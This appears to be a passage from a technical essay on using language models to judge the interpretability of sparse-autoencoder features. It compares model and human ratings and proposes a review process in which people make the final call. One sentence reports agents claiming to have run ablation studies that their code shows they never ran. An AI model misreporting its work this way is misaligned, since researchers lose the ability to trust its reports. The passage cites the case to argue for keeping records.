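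*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* also reports correlations for several models on 56 features. Four strong models mostly correlated with each other at 0.85 to 0.90 and with the human scores at 0.76 to 0.84. A small Llama model reached only 0.52 with the human scores, so agreement with people depends on which model is the judge.

Noise could explain much of why the strong models agree more with each other than with people, though they may also share habits that people lack. People did 10 to 20 tests per feature, while each model did 100. Suppose the true accuracies of features average 64%, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. If a person and a model had the same true accuracy on every feature, their measured scores would correlate at about 0.91 with 15 tests per feature for the person and 100 for the model. Two identical models with 100 tests each would reach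 0.97.

Fuzzing scores are also preferable to detection scores because they correlated more strongly with human accuracy (0.77 versus 0.48). This may be because fuzzing and the five-text task both mark particular tokens, while detection doesn't. Detection's weaker correlation is a reason for caution about the experts' poor detection scores in Parkhamchuk and Payne's study.

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* used two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, as the only judges in its dashboard review. They rated 75 anonymous dashboards from 1 to 5 for how well the examples fitted together. Dashboards from the standard SAE averaged 3.59. Those from a compressed version with 2.6 times fewer decoder values averaged 3.72, and those from a version with 73 times fewer averaged 2.83. The two judges' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.74.

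That figure shows that the ratings are fairly repeatable, but not that people would agree with them. A rank correlation also ignores differences in strictness. If one judge gave every feature a point less than the other, the correlation would be 1, but the two could accept very different numbers of features. Each dashboard showed only the 15 strongest activations, so neither judge could have noticed a second meaning that appeared only in weaker ones.

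Models can agree because they are right or because they make the same mistakes. Suppose two models each match careful human verdicts on 85% of features. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree with each other on

$$0.85^2 + 0.15^2 = 74.5\%$$

of features. If they made exactly the same mistakes, they would agree on all of them. Agreement well above 75% would therefore be a warning sign in this case, because it would mean that the models tend to fail together. They could easily do so if both learned from similar text, followed the same instructions and saw the same incomplete dashboard. Adding a third model wouldn't reveal a mistake that all three make.

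### A workable division of labour

Language models are best suited to the parts of a review whose results a program can check. They can propose descriptions, write near misses and paraphrases, and look for counterexamples. A program should then run the texts and compare the activations. A simple rule that flags any feature that activates more strongly on the control text than on the target would have caught Opus 5's mistake with Portuguese.

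The team also needs to keep each experiment's code and records, because an agent's own report may be wrong. In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, the researcher Chenhao Tan describes agents that claimed to have run ablation studies when the code showed they had not. In an ablation study, researchers remove part of a system to see what changes.

People should write the acceptance criteria, since these depend on what the team wants the features for. They should also make the final decision on every feature that the team makes a claim about. Models can still save them a lot of reading. For a shortlist of 200, the review could go like this:

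1. People judge 50 randomly chosen features before they see any verdicts from the model.
2. The model judges all 200, using the same criteria and the option of answering "unsure".
3. The team compares the verdicts on the 50 features that both have judged.
4. If the agreement is good enough, people read every other feature that the model accepted or was unsure about.

Suppose the model gives the same verdict as the people on 45 of the 50 features, an agreement rate of 90% with a 95% interval from 78% to 97%. Suppose also that it accepts 40 of the 200 features, is unsure about 20 and rejects 140. About 15 of the 60 accepted or unsure features will already be among the 50, so people have about 45 more dashboards to read, for a total of 95 instead of 200.

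The team can also use the random 50 to check the model's rejections, since the model will have rejected about 35 of them. If people accept none of these, the team can be 95% confident that the model was wrong about at most about 8% of its 140 rejections, or 11 features. If people accept several, they should read the rest of the rejected features themselves.

The model needs to judge the control features too, mixed in with the shortlist and without seeing their scores. The team should compare the model's judgments with people's again whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the concept. A model that agrees with people about which features detect Portuguese may not agree with them about which features detect flattery.
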